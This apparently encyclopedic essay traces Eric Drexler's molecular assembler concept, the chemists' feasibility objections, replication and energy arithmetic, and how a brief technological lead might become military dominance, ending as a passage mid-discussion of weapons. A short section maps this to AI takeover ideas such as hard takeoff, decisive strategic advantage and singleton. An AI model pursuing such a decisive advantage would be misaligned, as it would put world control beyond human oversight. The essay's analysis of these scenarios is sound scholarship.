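# The Assembler Breakthrough and the Idea of a Decisive Lead in Artificial Intelligence

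## What an assembler was and why people in the 1980s expected one

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds things by placing atoms or small molecules under programmed control. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected assemblers to make almost any product, including more assemblers, from common materials. He called their arrival the assembler breakthrough and compared its likely effects to those of the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined.

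Nobody has built such a machine. The idea matters outside chemistry because Drexler and others argued that the first group with a working, self-copying assembler could gain overwhelming power within days, before any rival could respond. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later made similar claims about the first group to build a very capable AI system.

### The machine Drexler described

Drexler contrasted bulk technology, which handles atoms by the trillion in everything from flint chipping to silicon chips, with molecular technology, which would handle them individually. The assembler was to be the main tool of molecular technology. He pictured a box supporting a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, with roughly a million atoms in the whole device. A reader behind the box would run a tape, a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions much as holes do on punched paper. The reader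 would turn the bumps into mechanical signals that move the arm and change the chemical tool at its tip. Conveyors would bring in molecules for fuel and building material. The arm would press each new piece against a chosen spot on the unfinished object, where a chemical reaction would bond it in place.

An arm and a tape cannot copy themselves without help, so Drexler added more arms to hold the work, machinery to turn ordinary chemicals into usable parts, and a simple mechanical computer, which alone would take about 100 million atoms. The result is a replicator, which can make a complete copy of itself, including the instructions for copying. He estimated that this would take about fifteen minutes. He thought the system could make goods instead of copies if only its programming were changed.

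His example was a rocket engine. An operator floods a steel vat with a milky fluid full of assemblers. A "seed" at the bottom holds the plans, and assemblers stick to it and to one another until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Fresh fluid then brings in fuel and raw material and carries off heat. The assemblers lay down diamond fibre for strength and sapphire where the surface must resist heat. The job takes less than a day, and the engine is over 90 percent lighter than a metal one.

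Drexler introduced the machine under the heading "Universal Assemblers", and the phrase has caused confusion ever since. Freitas and Merkle, who have designed an assembler of their own, point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that he used it only in that heading, and they quote a later passage in Drexler's book saying that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". He repeated the point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), saying he had never claimed that assemblers were universal in the strong sense that a Turing machine, the abstract model of a general-purpose computer, is. That is fair, but readers who took the stronger meaning had some excuse, since he wrote under the same heading that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". For the strategic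 argument, a machine that could make weapons, computers and itself from cheap inputs would be enough.

### Where the idea came from

The theory of self-copying machines is older than any proposal to build them from molecules. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann outlined how a machine could reproduce. A machine carrying a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by using one set of instructions twice. A constructor follows the instructions to build a new machine. A copier then duplicates the instructions without interpreting them and puts the copy in the new machine. Two years later Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, and biologists later found that cells follow the same principle.

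The idea of working at very small scale came from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He asked why one could not write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, and described using machines to build smaller machines, down to the level of molecules. *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* credits the word "nanotechnology" to Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for processing materials by one atom or one molecule. Drexler popularized the word in the 1980s and used it to mean assemblers. As others applied it to fine particles and small electronic devices, he renamed his goal molecular manufacturing, the production of goods by machines that control where individual molecules bond.

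Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed that chemists begin by learning to design proteins, then use them to make machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. Heat keeps every molecule in motion, but Drexler argued, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, that the vibrations in typical structures cover only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a molecular arm could still reach its target. He speculated that the method might make most structures of technological interest.

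Drexler's best evidence was the ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell that reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies to make a protein. Biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty separate molecules, mixed them in a test tube, and obtained working ribosomes again. Drexler used such cases to answer doubts that molecular machinery could work despite heat and quantum uncertainty. Cells could not live if these made it unworkable, and the DNA-copying machinery of some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads its own work.

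The ribosome is only partial evidence that an assembler could work, however, because an assembler would have to do more. A ribosome handles only amino acids, adds them only to the end of a chain, and produces soft, folded proteins. An assembler would have to handle many kinds of molecule, attach them anywhere on a solid object, and build in metal, ceramic or diamond. Drexler proposed getting there in stages. Protein machines would build tougher machines, which would be the assemblers, much as people once used their hands to make steel tools.

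Biotechnology made the early part of this succession look close. Laboratory machines could string together DNA in a chosen order, and Eli Lilly was selling human insulin made by bacteria. William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech had asked in print whether designing enzymes from scratch was ten or fifteen years off, and had answered, "Perhaps not that long." Drexler admitted that nobody could yet predict how a long natural protein would fold, but he argued that engineers had an easier task than biologists because they could choose proteins that fold predictably. In 1986 he expected assemblers and related technologies to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036.

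### The Cold War and the four-step argument

Drexler wrote while the United States and the Soviet Union were still armed rivals, and he expected governments to control the first assemblers because of their military importance. He called whichever organisation or government built one first the leading force. He expected competition to drive somebody to build one. Aerospace companies would want diamond fibre by the ton, armed forces would want whatever their opponents might have, and each step towards assemblers would pay for itself. The US Naval Research Laboratory had held two international workshops on molecular electronic devices, and Japan had reportedly begun a programme on self-assembling molecular motors and computers. Drexler thought only worldwide destruction or worldwide controls could stop the race.

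He still held this view after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 2003 letter published in Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be equivalent to "unilateral disarmament".

The strategic argument has four steps:

1. **Fast copying.** An assembler system can build another like itself very quickly, so a single machine becomes an enormous stock of machines within days.
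2. **A sudden threshold.** Little changes until the first general-purpose assembler works. After that, designs that engineers have prepared in advance become hardware almost at once.
3. **A lead that becomes force.** The group that crosses the threshold first turns a short head start into weapons and production that no rival can match.
4. **A leader that prevents rivals from catching up.** The group uses its position to stop others from building assemblers of their own, or to dictate the terms on which they may.

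Each step can fail on its own. Copying might be fast, but several groups might achieve it in the same month. Or a leader might be strong enough to stop its rivals but choose not to.

Three terms from the debate about AI describe ideas similar to those in the assembler scenario. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for others to respond, usually over minutes to days. It roughly matches fast copying and the sudden threshold combined. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, which matches the lead that becomes force. A *singleton*, also Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single effective decision-making agency at the highest level, and it is one possible result if the leader holds its rivals back.

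### The dispute over feasibility

Many chemists thought an assembler could not work. Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a chemistry degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took Drexler's papers to chemists there and reported their objections in *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Their main complaint was that Drexler treated atoms like wooden balls on sticks. Robert Silbey, an MIT professor, said that real molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave as the mechanical drawings implied. Garfinkel added that a lone atom sticks to almost anything, so an assembler's arm might not have the energy to release one it had picked up. Larger fragments are easier to release, but in nature each kind needs a protein shaped to fit it. The assembler also could not image the atoms it was moving, because light of atomic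 wavelength is X-rays, and a device that small would probably break apart producing them.

Drexler replied in the same feature and conceded a point about wording. On whether assemblers would build things a single atom at a time, he wrote, "In general, probably not." They would position reactive molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and each reaction would add one or several atoms. The arm would pick up specialised tools with a standard handle, so it would not need to grip everything. Parts would arrive on a conveyor already facing the right way, so it would not need to see. Random diffusion, on which living cells rely, would bring raw molecules from the surrounding solution to enzyme-like machinery, which would load the conveyor.

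Garfinkel objected that saying a limited set of tools could build a wide variety of products restated the problem. Drexler answered that synthetic chemists and living organisms both make a great variety of products with few tools. That comparison only partly supports him, because neither chemists nor organisms build arbitrary three-dimensional designs in diamond.

One exchange shows how hard the question was to settle on paper. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had noticed ring-shaped molecules in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer that looked too unstable to exist. Drexler answered that such rings react when they bump into one another, and that a machine holding them in place would prevent this. He reported that Danheiser agreed when telephoned. Garfinkel complained, with some justification, that anyone who disproved one arrangement of atoms would simply be shown another. Drexler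 offered his drawings as evidence that machines with certain abilities were physically possible. Critics could not refute that claim by showing that one part would fail, and its defenders could not confirm it without building something.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him started in nanotechnology. Ten years later, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon the world would see Drexler's robots and answered "never". *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, a mailing-list message by Hal Finney (2001), quotes his reasoning. A chemical bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so a machine must control all of those atoms to control a reaction. Smalley assumed that each atom would need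 its own manipulator. The reaction happens in a space about one nanometre across, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit into it together. They are also too sticky, because the atom being moved will cling to the finger that moves it.

In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without any such fingers and that assemblers would not need them either. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he raised a better objection. The enzymes we know work in water and cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, so a machine that relied on them could build little beyond the materials of living things. He asked what dry chemistry, if any, Drexler had in mind that would be as precise as an enzyme.

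Drexler described a nanofactory, a later design that replaces free-moving, self-copying assemblers with molecular machines fixed to a factory floor. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than enzymes, would bring molecules together so that only the intended sites could meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate control. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way might make "a very, very short list".

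Drexler had the better argument about fingers, because the ribosome is a counterexample to any claim that controlled chemistry requires one manipulator per atom. The length of Smalley's list is a question for experiment, but Drexler answered it chiefly with calculation, above all in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). One design in the book, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, is an arm 100 nanometres long with about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. Drexler calculated that it might misplace a molecular fragment only once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, but nobody has been able to build the arm and check. A later essay, Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*, says that nobody knows whether Smalley was right.

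### What chemists have built since

People can move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a very sharp tip close to a surface and can push atoms around as well as image them. *Nanoarchitectonics Revolution and Evolution* recalls the most famous case, the letters "IBM" drawn in xenon atoms. Bonding atoms into a solid machine is much harder than arranging them on a surface. Even arranging them is slow, and *Nanostructured Silica with Anchoring Units* describes it as complicated and hard to imagine in a manufacturing process.

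Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning molecules is a closer test of Drexler's proposal. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* addresses this method and starts from the dispute over "fingers". Smalley thought that lining up molecules would take too many fingers, but a flat surface helps to align them by confining them to two dimensions. Success here counts against the claim that nobody can steer a reaction mechanically. It is little evidence that solid, three-dimensional objects can be built this way, because they have no flat surface to align the molecules. The probe's tip is also part of a laboratory instrument vastly larger than anything it assembles.

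Other chemists have made the machines themselves out of molecules. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* notes. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* reports a molecule that carries a short chain of amino acids between two places on a molecular base. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* applies Drexler's word "assembler" to a chemical system that makes chain molecules. The same paper describes the catalytic uses of molecular machines as being at the proof-of-concept stage. None of these devices can build an arbitrary design.

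As of late 2026, researchers can position atoms, join some molecules one at a time, and make molecules that perform simple mechanical tasks. No published work shows a general-purpose assembler, a nanofactory, or any artificial molecular machine that builds a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals. Protein design has advanced greatly since 1986, but nobody has used it to build the tougher machines that Drexler expected to follow. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organised effort might build them, and that forecast has held. The latest date in his original range is still ten years away.

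The route he sketched in 2015 is gradual. It begins with a soft device made of biological molecules, which works in solution rather like a 3D printer with a resolution of about a nanometre. Each generation of tools helps build a harder and more capable one, and mechanical transport gradually takes over from the solvent. In 1986 he had also described a path of many small steps, but he still expected its results to arrive with "unprecedented suddenness".

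## Why the breakthrough was expected to be sudden

Drexler expected the breakthrough to be sudden for three reasons. Assemblers would copy themselves quickly, the same machines could switch from one product to almost any other, and engineers would already have designs ready, a practice he called design-ahead.

### Copying in a thousand seconds

Drexler calculated the copying time from the number of atoms in a replicator and the number it can place per second. He estimated that the arms, tape reader, chemical machinery and computer would total less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error.

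Drexler assumed that an assembler would handle a million atoms per second. Fast enzymes such as carbonic anhydrase process almost a million molecules per second, and small limbs can move faster than large ones. An insect's wing is about a thousand times shorter than a human arm and can beat about a thousand times as often. An assembler's arm would be some fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so a million motions per second would be like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

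At a million atoms per second, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Bacteria can copy themselves in about the same time under good conditions. Drexler counted only one working arm, although he expected a real system to have several, so the figure is cautious on his own assumptions. Robert Freitas later estimated, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), that a basic replicator with two arms might need only 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. He thought copying in one second was probably out of reach, because arms moving that fast would generate a great deal of heat and make more mistakes.

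A single machine that did nothing but build copies would make 36 of them in ten hours. The total grows much faster if every copy also builds copies, because it then doubles every 1,000 seconds. Starting from one replicator, the number after *t* seconds is

N = 2<sup>t/1,000</sup>

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings at 1,000 seconds each, and 2<sup>36</sup> is about 68.7 billion. This matches the "over 68 billion" in Drexler's text, which Freitas and Merkle reprint.

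Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Both figures are arithmetically correct. If the atoms are mostly carbon, a billion of them weigh about 2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> kilograms. A metric ton is then about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> replicators, which takes 65 doublings, or 18 hours. The Earth's mass, about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms, takes 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

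The Earth figure only illustrates how doubling works. Drexler said so himself, adding that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. Freitas's later figures indicate how soon carbon and energy would run short. He estimated that the Earth's crust holds about 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms of carbon, less than two millionths of the planet's mass. Ordinary rock contains almost no fuel, and its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs he reviewed need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. These limits don't affect the strategic argument, which requires only tons of machinery, because any chemical plant could supply a ton of raw material.

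The time needed to reach a ton depends far more on the copying time than on the size of the first machine. If each replicator weighed a thousand times less than Drexler assumed and still took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the total would reach a ton less than three hours later. If each copy took ten times as long, reaching a ton would take ten times as long. The table shows the same calculation for slower machines, each starting from one replicator of a billion atoms with supplies that never run short.

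| Time to make one copy | Time to reach one ton | Time to reach a million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.7 days | 3.6 days |
| 1 day | 65 days | 85 days |
| 1 month | 5.5 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 65 years | 85 years |

A single microscopic machine could produce a jump "within days" only if it could copy itself in roughly an hour or less. If copying took a month, other countries would have years to respond.

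### What would slow the copying down

Drexler acknowledged that replicators multiply exponentially only until they run short of room or raw material, and that large objects are slow to build from atoms even with plenty of machines. He imagined a flat sheet covered with assembler arms, each responsible for a patch 100 atoms wide. A patch holds about 10,000 atoms per layer, so an arm placing a million atoms per second completes 100 layers per second. At that rate the sheet takes about an hour to build up the thickness of paper, and over a year to make a slab a metre thick. Faster arms could raise the speed to more than a metre per day, but the heat from one square metre could then cook hundreds of steaks at once and might wreck the machinery.

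His solution was to work on many small pieces in parallel. Building a house by gluing single grains of sand to the walls would take decades. It would go much faster if some machines first glued grains into bricks, many bricks at a time, and others stacked the bricks. In the molecular version, which engineers call convergent assembly, small machines make small blocks, larger machines join these into larger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. Making the small parts then produces most of the heat, far from the final assembly site.

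Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which each stage joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide. They assume that the last stage, which produces an object a metre across, takes about 100 seconds. They note elsewhere in the book that mechanical arms of different sizes can move their tips at about the same speed. A half-sized arm therefore covers its shorter distances in half the time. The second-to-last stage would then take 50 seconds, the one before it 25, and so on. If so, all the stages together would take less than 200 seconds, which would solve the slab problem.

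Energy use is harder to avoid. Freitas estimated that this kind of chemistry would dissipate about 100 million joules per kilogram of product. That figure is not excessive, since Freitas and Merkle give a theoretical minimum for placing one carbon atom that is equivalent to about 56 million joules per kilogram, and they rate the efficiency of their own proposed assembler as very low.

At 100 million joules per kilogram, doubling the mass of replicators from half a ton to a ton in 1,000 seconds takes 50 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Ten doublings later, reaching about a thousand tons takes 50 gigawatts. Ten doublings after that, reaching about a million tons takes 50 terawatts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put all human energy use in 1998 at about 12 terawatts. So copying every 1,000 seconds could last most of a day at best. After that, the stock of machines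 could grow only as fast as its power supply.

A fixed supply of one gigawatt would allow about 860 tons of product per day, with no further doubling. Drexler expected assemblers to build their own solar collectors, which would let growth continue at a slower pace. A collector that weighs one kilogram and delivers 100 watts per square metre would need a million seconds of sunshine, or nearly twelve days, to gather the energy to make another kilogram of machinery. A collector ten times lighter would need a little over one day. On these rough numbers, the first thousand tons could arrive within about a day, given a very large power supply, but each later doubling on sunlight would take days or weeks.

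Freitas developed his own limits for a different danger, usually called grey goo, in which runaway replicators feed on living things and turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. Ignoring heat, he calculated that a single replicator with a copying time of 100 seconds could in theory convert the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds. Replicators working slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months, almost 7,000 times as long. Faster ones would run hotter, and the authorities could detect them sooner. McCluskey (2000), in a mailing list reply titled *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, doubted that all of the heat would have to make the replicators run hotter, and thought there were strategies for avoiding it.

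Only some of these limits apply to a government or company that copies assemblers on purpose. Runaway replicators would have to find their own chemicals, and Freitas calculated that a shortage of sulfur in the environment could make copying up to 41 times slower. They would also have to spread, and he estimated that replicators drifting on the wind from one site would need about a month to cover the globe. A factory can order sulfur and doesn't need to spread, but it needs power and cooling in amounts that would be hard to hide.

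Freitas and Merkle add that replicators will probably wear out or get damaged after some number of copies, and that their owners may stop the copying once they have enough machines and want products instead. Switching to products late adds little delay. An owner who copies for 18 hours and then sets the whole ton of replicators to work can have a ton of products in roughly the time a replicator takes to copy itself once.

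### Ready-made parts and general-purpose machines

People had studied self-copying factories before Drexler, but those factories used ordinary machinery. A 1980 NASA study considered a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. It would have to make its own parts as well as assemble them.

Drexler explained that a machine that copies itself is hard to build because it must be able to make every kind of part it contains. Any equipment added to make one part brings new parts that must also be made. Electronic chips are the worst case, since the equipment for making them is far too bulky to fit inside a small replicator. Engineers in NASA-sponsored studies had therefore proposed what he called semireplicators, which would make most of their own mass in space and import a few sophisticated parts from Earth.

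Imports limit the growth of self-replicating factories off Earth. If one percent of each new factory's mass must come from Earth, every ton of imports yields 100 tons of factory. If the share falls to a tenth of a percent, the same ton yields 1,000 tons, but the total still grows only as fast as the shipments. Once the factories can make every part themselves, which engineers call closure, they can keep doubling for as long as energy and raw material last. Steady progress towards closure could therefore end in an abrupt change in growth, which gives some support to the idea of a sudden threshold.

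Drexler argued that molecular replicators would avoid most of this difficulty because "their parts are atoms, and atoms come ready-made." The standard designs also use only eight elements, which Freitas lists as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, silicon, sulfur, phosphorus and fluorine. The lunar factory, by contrast, would have to turn ore into thousands of finished components before it could assemble anything.

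Calling atoms "ready-made" is a little generous, though, because they come bound up in other substances, and somebody has to separate and purify these or build molecular machinery that can. The factory design in Drexler's *Nanosystems* starts from small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid, as Freitas and Merkle describe, so it would need an ordinary chemical industry to supply it. It would depend on that industry only lightly, since such chemicals are cheap and many firms make them. It is more doubtful whether a small set of molecular tools can join atoms in all the ways a replicator needs, which Drexler and Smalley disputed.

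Generality would also make change faster once the machines existed. In ordinary industry a new product needs new tools, new suppliers and often a new plant, but a replicator would need only new programming to make it. A replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds could build something else of its own size just as fast, and a ton of replicators could soon make a ton of another product.

Some people outside chemistry found this the most striking part of the idea. A speaker in *The Autodesk File*, a history of the software company Autodesk on the Fourmilab website, held up a vacuum tube and said that it contained about 10<sup>23</sup> atoms. One machine adding an atom every second would take far longer than the age of the universe to build it, so making large objects this way would require machines that copy themselves. With such machines, he said, an invention on Monday could be in mass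 production by the following Friday.

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, points out that general-purpose machines are a poor way to make large numbers of the same thing. In one chapter, a visitor from the present tours an imaginary museum of molecular manufacturing and sees rows of general-purpose arms, each with its own computer under the floor. The visitor learns that a machine with no flexible arms, in which parts move along on belts and join at fixed points, would be far more efficient.

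If so, the first commercially useful machines may be specialised, each making a single kind of memory chip or sensor. Industries would then change one after another as engineers built a machine for each. The sudden change across all of technology that Drexler expected requires a machine general enough to make its own successors, and specialised machines could be in use for years before anyone has a general one.

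### Designs prepared in advance

Fast copying and general-purpose machines would turn a design into hardware quickly, but someone would have to produce the design first. Drexler noted in the 1980s that teams of engineers typically took five to ten years to develop a new space system. If design had to wait for the first assembler, years might pass before there was much worth building, and rivals could use that time to catch up.

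Drexler expected design work to start before assemblers existed. In *Engines of Creation*, he argued that engineers could use computer models of molecules to design machines that nobody could yet build. They would allow generous margins for error and prepare alternatives in case a design failed. Companies and governments that saw assemblers coming would have strong reason to begin at once. When the first assembler worked, engineers could quickly build machines from years of accumulated designs.

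The argument relies on designs working the first time, or nearly so. Drexler thought this more likely for molecular machines than for ordinary ones. Engineers today must test constantly because bulk materials are unpredictable. Nobody can predict exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because tiny cracks and processing details affect the result. A machine with every atom in its intended place would have no such hidden flaws, so he expected designers to experiment only where testing was quicker or cheaper than calculation, or where they lacked basic knowledge.

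Precise construction prevents manufacturing flaws, but it can't fix a design based on a wrong idea of how the molecules behave. The dispute over the unstable rings in Drexler's mechanical computer concerned this kind of error. Without an assembler to test designs, engineers might spend years basing new designs on the same mistake.

Such mistakes might be quick to correct once testing became possible. *Unbounding the Future* contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take decades, with software, where it takes minutes or hours. In a chapter on the Foresight Institute's site, the book predicts that experiments with even the first molecular manipulators would be reasonably fast. On this view, faulty designs would delay the leap by an unpredictable number of rounds of testing.

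In his fifth chapter, Drexler added computers that do some of the designing. His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that used rules of thumb to explore a subject and then revised those rules. Lenat gave it the rules of a naval war game called Traveller TCS and a program for simulating battles. EURISKO designed fleets overnight, and each morning Lenat discarded the bad ones and helped the program. One of the resulting fleets won the national championship in 1981, and a different one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the results and EURISKO with about 40 percent.

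Drexler expected later programs of this type to invent molecular machines, using simulated molecules instead of simulated battles. He concluded that such programs would bring the breakthrough sooner, by helping chemists build an assembler, and would also make the leap after it larger. Engineers could design ahead faster, so more designs would be ready to build as soon as the breakthrough came.

Automation would speed up design, but it would also shorten the wait for the first assembler, which leaves less time for design. These effects partly offset each other. If automation doubled the speed of design but halved the wait, the number of finished designs would stay the same. The claim that automation makes the leap larger therefore assumes that it speeds up design more than it speeds up the building of the assembler. This is plausible, because design can take place entirely on computers, while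 building the first assembler requires slow laboratory work.

The stock of designs would also run out, and progress would then slow to the speed at which engineers could design new things. Drexler expected assemblers to remove this limit too, by building much faster computers. He described a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would run a brain-like system a million times faster than a human brain. It would use 15 megawatts, need a large flow of water to cool it, and do a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds. Many fields of technology would then quickly reach the limits set by natural law.

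That later leap is less certain than the first, as Drexler partly acknowledged. He wrote that programming genuine artificial intelligence would require new science and so could not be firmly predicted. He thought engineers could avoid this problem by copying the structure of the brain, but that depends on using molecular machines to map it cell by cell.

Rivals can also design ahead, since the work requires computers, software and knowledge of chemistry but not an assembler. Suppose that two countries have equally good designs and one gets its assembler three months before the other. Until the rival gets its own, only the leader can build what it has designed. The rival can then make the same leap just as suddenly.

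Design-ahead thus makes a lead more valuable while it lasts but doesn't lengthen it, and it helps the rival catch up once the rival has its own assembler. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to get further ahead in design, perhaps with computers like the sapphire block, or to prevent the rival from finishing its assembler.

### Expensive prototypes and rivals close behind

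By 1991 Drexler and his co-authors could picture a much slower start. In one scenario in *Unbounding the Future* (the text on the Foresight Institute's site), Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory. The Japanese announce their results but keep their methods secret, which "scarcely delays the diffusion of the basic technology." A French laboratory that had already begun work soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles. The United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding.

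The early machines in this story, Japan's second-generation assemblers, make small quantities of sensors, electronic devices and scientific instruments but do not transform anything. Some of these products are worth buying even at a hundred dollars per molecule. Engineers have plans for assemblers that could make the same devices for less than a trillionth of a dollar each. The long-term hope is to make almost anything cheaply.

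These stages are far apart. If one of the devices contains a million atoms, a gram holds about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> of them. At a hundred dollars each, the gram would cost five billion billion dollars. At a trillionth of a dollar each, it would cost $50,000. That price might be acceptable for a memory chip but hardly for a rocket engine, so nobody could turn such machines into tons of equipment in a day.

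The book's museum tour includes a similar early product, a memory chip built in a dish of liquid. The visitor watches it being built from 2:15 in the afternoon until 1:00 in the morning. The finished memory layer is a tenth as thick as a sheet of paper and smaller than a postage stamp. A guide explains that the company later made the process a thousand times faster. That took a few years of engineering and would cut the time to about 40 seconds.

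These stories were written to help readers imagine a range of futures and are not evidence about what would happen. But they show that Drexler did not think the leap had to come with the first working device. His 1986 account already allowed for this to some extent, since he expected cruder protein machines to come before the assembler. The arithmetic of imported parts also supports this view. Progress towards a machine that makes all its own parts could be slow and public, and growth could still change abruptly when somebody completed one.

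A slow approach would matter mainly because rivals could see it. In the Japanese scenario, all three powers have assembler programmes while the products are still expensive toys. Whoever first builds a cheap, fast, self-copying system will have competitors that already know most of what is needed. Its lead then depends on how quickly each power gets from costly prototypes to that system. A country whose prototype came a year late could be anywhere from a month to several years behind by then. The slow start in this scenario still leads to a secret arms race, in which planners fear that whoever gets ahead could strike before the others have defences ready.

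### The move to fixed factories

Drexler's later designs did away with the free-moving replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had just published with Chris Phoenix. They argued that machines that do not copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. Drexler also complained that talk of grey goo had frightened the public and drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition.

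The change was less abrupt than it may have seemed to readers who knew only *Engines of Creation*. The 1991 museum tour already had molecular arms fixed in rows beside a conveyor belt. A year later, in *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked out the capacity of such a factory. In Freitas and Merkle's summary, the design has ten stages of machinery, each larger and slower than the one before. It weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of products per hour, in pieces up to roughly 20 centimetres across.

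No single arm in this factory can copy itself, but Freitas and Merkle point out that the whole factory could produce another in about an hour if it can make every kind of part it contains. That is slower than the 1,000 seconds Drexler's replicator takes to copy itself, but the factory starts at a kilogram, while the replicator starts too small to see. Ten doublings turn one kilogram into a ton, so an owner with enough power and raw material could have a ton of factories in ten hours, compared with 18 hours for a ton of Drexler's replicators, and a thousand tons in twenty hours.

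Fixed factories remove the danger of runaway replication but still allow rapid growth. A machine bolted to a bench and fed with purified chemicals cannot escape and live on leaves and soil. Freitas and Merkle report that in 2004 Drexler used the word "autoproductive" for systems that need outside help to copy themselves because, for safety reasons, they lack some essential ability. This hardly restricts the owner, who supplies the help, so the word "exponential" in the title of the 2004 paper is accurate.

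The factory route affects how sudden the breakthrough could be, because somebody has to build the first kilogram of machinery. Growing from a billion atoms to a kilogram takes about 55 doublings. At an hour each, this would take a little over two days, but only if the tiny starting machine could already make and assemble everything in the finished factory. Otherwise, engineers would have to develop the larger stages one by one, with no guarantee that each would work. That could take years, and it would be hard to keep secret because the work would need many specialists and suppliers.

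Power use would also reveal a large build-up. At 100 million joules per kilogram, one desktop factory running at full capacity would draw about 28 kilowatts, which an ordinary building could supply. A thousand tons of them would draw 28 gigawatts. A leader that wanted to move quickly could use existing power stations, take time to build new ones, or settle for fewer factories and choose their products carefully.

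## How a short lead could become overwhelming military force

To gain military force from a stock of assemblers or nanofactories, its owner has to turn it into weapons, deploy them, and trust them enough to risk a war. In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that a state could do this so quickly that rivals only a short time behind might never recover.

### From factories to weapons

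Drexler expected replicating assemblers to become abundant "in a matter of days". The state that owned them could program them to copy existing weapons in better materials. It could also build new weapons its engineers had designed in advance, including "programmable germs", computer-controlled replicators that would wage a kind of germ warfare. He concluded that such a state "could rapidly create a decisive military force", if not overnight, then with unprecedented speed.

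Copying existing weapons would need the least new knowledge, because armed forces already know what those weapons can do and how to use them. With better materials, the same supplies would make more weapons. In a letter addressed to the US president and published by Edge, Drexler later predicted aerospace vehicles with 98 percent less structural mass. At that rate, the mass of one airframe today would be enough for fifty. The saving applies only to the structure, since a missile would still need its explosive. A much lighter missile would also handle differently, so engineers would have to do more than duplicate the existing design. They would have to redesign and test its controls.

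Nuclear weapons would be harder to copy than conventional ones. Ordinary high explosives consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, all of which the standard assembler designs use. A nuclear warhead needs particular isotopes of uranium or plutonium, which an assembler cannot make from other elements because it only rearranges atoms.

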